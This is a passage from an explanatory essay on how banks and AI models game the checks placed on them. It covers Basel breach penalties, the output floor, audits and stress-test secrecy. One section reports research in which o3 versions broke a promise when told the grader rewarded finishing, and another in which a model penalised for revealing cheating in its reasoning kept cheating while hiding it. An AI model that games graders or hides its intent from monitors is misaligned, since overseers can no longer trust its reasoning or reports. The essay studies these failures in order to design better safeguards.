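|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

Banks' risk estimates in 2002–2006, when the figure was low, were if anything too high for such calm markets. But a supervisor who took the lack of breaches as proof of good models would have been badly surprised by the financial crisis. A drop of one standard deviation in a bank's capital also led to 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Market conditions alone can't easily explain this increase, because the comparison allowed for shocks that affected every bank.

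The penalty seems to have influenced behaviour too. Under the Basel guidelines, a bank faces closer supervision and a higher capital requirement once it has five breaches in a year. Banks just over this line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that banks under the line have a strong reason to stay there, while those over it have already incurred much of the penalty. A lender that fined its software vendor for exceeding a quota of flags would create a similar incentive. Fining the vendor for each confirmed error instead would avoid the sudden jump in cost.

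### A simple floor under a complex model

Regulators have since brought back a simple rule to limit the models. Under the *output floor*, part of the Basel III agreement of 2017, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the standard weights in the rulebook. It must use the higher of the models' figure and 72.5% of the standard figure.

*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) repeats an example from the Basel Committee. A bank's models give a total of 76 and the standard weights give 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5, so the bank must hold capital against 101.5 instead of 76. If the requirement is 8%, its required capital rises from 6.08 to 8.12, which is still less than the 11.2 that the standard weights alone would require.

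The floor removes the reward for understating risk beyond a certain point, but it doesn't trigger a review. This bank would gain nothing by lowering its figure from 76 to 70. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, it can also limit the effect of many small understatements that wouldn't be noticeable in any single loan. The bank could still understate its risk substantially without reaching the floor, for example by reporting 105 when the honest figure was 130.

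When the floor applies, the bank's capital again depends on the standard weights, which partly restores the old incentive to choose the riskier loans within each category. A simple rule can limit how far an owner exploits a model, but the rule's own weaknesses matter more whenever that limit applies.

The EU is phasing in the floor, which is at 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030. The UK published its final rules in January 2026 and will introduce most of them on 1 January 2027, phasing in the floor gradually, according to Eurofi (2026). A US proposal from March 2026 would instead stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk, so a general floor would have little effect.

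The level of the floor is still in dispute. Wilkes (2026) reports in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting the French push for lower requirements. Alexander (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, that a French official had argued that fixes to banks' models have already dealt with the variation the floor was meant to limit.

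Arnal and Lannoo disagree. The European Central Bank reviewed banks' models from 2016 to 2021, made over 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets. Large differences between banks still remained, and they see this as a reason to have a simple floor as well as inspections of each model. If the French official is right that the repairs have worked, the floor mainly raises costs for banks whose loans really are safe.

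### When a model learns what the check rewards

Training can have a similar effect on an AI model, even though the model has no capital to save. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what it predicts will score highly, even when its developers want something else.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. For some copies, the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. For others, they claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the job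 and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it predicted the grader would favor. These were intermediate versions, and the size of the trend varied across tests, so we can't tell from the figures how often a released model would behave this way. They do show that more training can make the problem worse.

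The result matters for disagreement triggers because Højmark and colleagues count a monitor on a deployed model as a kind of grader. A model that agrees with the rule because the rule is right behaves the same as one that agrees to satisfy the monitor, except in cases where the rule is wrong.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a related experiment in which they trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model stopped revealing the intention but kept cheating. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated its success.

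Training a model to avoid disagreement flags could cause the same kind of damage. In the example of 10,000 decisions, the independent model raises 1,850 flags, of which 1,425 (77%) are for right answers. A developer who penalised every flag would therefore mostly be penalising right answers. The model could avoid every penalty by copying the rule, but it would then make 1,500 errors instead of 500.

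Training on the reviewers' verdicts is better than training on the flags, but it also leaves the trigger with fewer errors to find. Suppose training corrects all 425 flagged errors and changes nothing else. The model now makes only 75 errors, but the rule makes the same ones, so the trigger can't catch them and all 1,425 remaining flags are false alarms. The organisation then needs a different rule or another way of choosing cases to review.

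A developer can also train on the trigger without meaning to. If it tests ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest flags, it is selecting for agreement with the rule. Giving a manager a bonus for reducing the flag rate has much the same effect. Flags should prompt investigation rather than serve as a score to improve.

To detect this problem, an organisation can keep a set of past cases where the rule is known to be wrong and the right answer is known. If an updated model agrees with the rule on more of these cases than its predecessor did, its errors are shifting towards cases that the trigger doesn't flag. The organisation has to keep the set out of training and should replace the cases from time to time.

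### Audits, extra rules and secrecy

Random audits are the hardest defence to exploit, because any case might be drawn. The previous sections used them to measure errors, but they can also deter an owner tempted to cheat. Game theorists study this as an *inspection game*, a type of model they developed during the Cold War for checking arms agreements.

Suppose a software vendor gains $200 from each unjustified approval that goes unnoticed, and pays a $6,000 penalty if an audit catches one. Cheating stops being profitable once the chance of an audit exceeds 200 / (200 + 6,000), or 3.2%. The review budget suggested earlier had 300 random audits a month for the 8,150 cases on which the rule and the independent model agree. Each case therefore has a 3.7% chance of being audited, which is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the organisation later cuts the audits to 100 a month, the penalty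 has to exceed about $16,000. If auditors also recognise only half of the bad approvals they see, it has to exceed about $32,000.

If an audit costs $20 and catching a bad approval saves $1,000, audits pay for themselves only while more than 2% of the audited approvals are bad. Once the audits deter cheating, they find almost nothing, and the organisation is tempted to cut them as a waste of money. If it does, cheating becomes worthwhile again. In the basic version of the game, where neither side can commit itself in advance, bad approvals settle at 2% however large the penalty is, because the organisation responds to a larger penalty by auditing less. It can keep the rate below 2% only by fixing an audit rate and keeping to it when the audits find nothing.

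The penalty also has to arrive soon enough to deter. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank short of capital may prefer to save capital today and risk a higher requirement later, when raising money might be easier. A fine also does not deter the model itself. An audit can only reveal the model's errors so that someone can correct or replace it.

Using several rules makes unflagged errors rarer. If a second rule is also wrong on 15% of cases, independently of the first, and disagreement with either rule raises a flag, the maximum number of unflagged errors falls from 1,500 to 225, the number of the 10,000 cases on which both rules are wrong. But even a perfect model would then raise 2,775 flags, nearly twice as many as before. If the rules share 600 errors, perhaps because the same committee wrote both, the maximum is 600.

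An organisation that can't handle the extra reviews could choose one of the two rules at random for each case. With a perfect model, this would again produce about 1,500 flags. A model error that only one rule shares would have an even chance of being flagged, and nobody could know beforehand which rule would apply.

Secrecy is the most controversial defence. People outside the review team will find it harder to stay just inside a threshold they don't know. US regulators have been arguing about a similar question of secrecy in bank stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The results affect how much capital the banks must hold.

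In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's board proposed publishing its stress-test models and inviting comments on them. Barr, a member of the board, voted against the proposal and explained why in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). Barr expected banks to move into assets whose risk the published models underestimated, and to make their balance sheets look safer for the test. Barr also expected one-sided comments, since banks would object to anything that raised their requirements and ignore anything that made them too low. The board also couldn't undo publication if it turned out to be a mistake.

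Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, supported the change, citing limited transparency, large swings in the results from year to year and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The board approved the final version six to one in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now ask every year for comments on the models and the recession scenarios. According to Barr, the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate by how much, so it is too early to say whether the gain in accountability was worth it.

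Secrecy does more harm with a disagreement trigger, because the main reason to use a simple rule is that people can check it. An applicant who can't see the rule can't point out that it used the wrong income. Secrecy also makes it easier for an organisation to set the threshold so high that almost nothing reaches a reviewer. Secrecy also may not last, because an owner who sees which cases come back from review can gradually work out the threshold.

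A reasonable compromise is to publish the rule and let an independent auditor see the exact thresholds and how often they change. If the model's developers and vendor have a reason to tune the model to the thresholds, the organisation can withhold the thresholds from them. The random draw should stay secret until the decisions are final, which doesn't stop applicants from checking how the rule applied to them.
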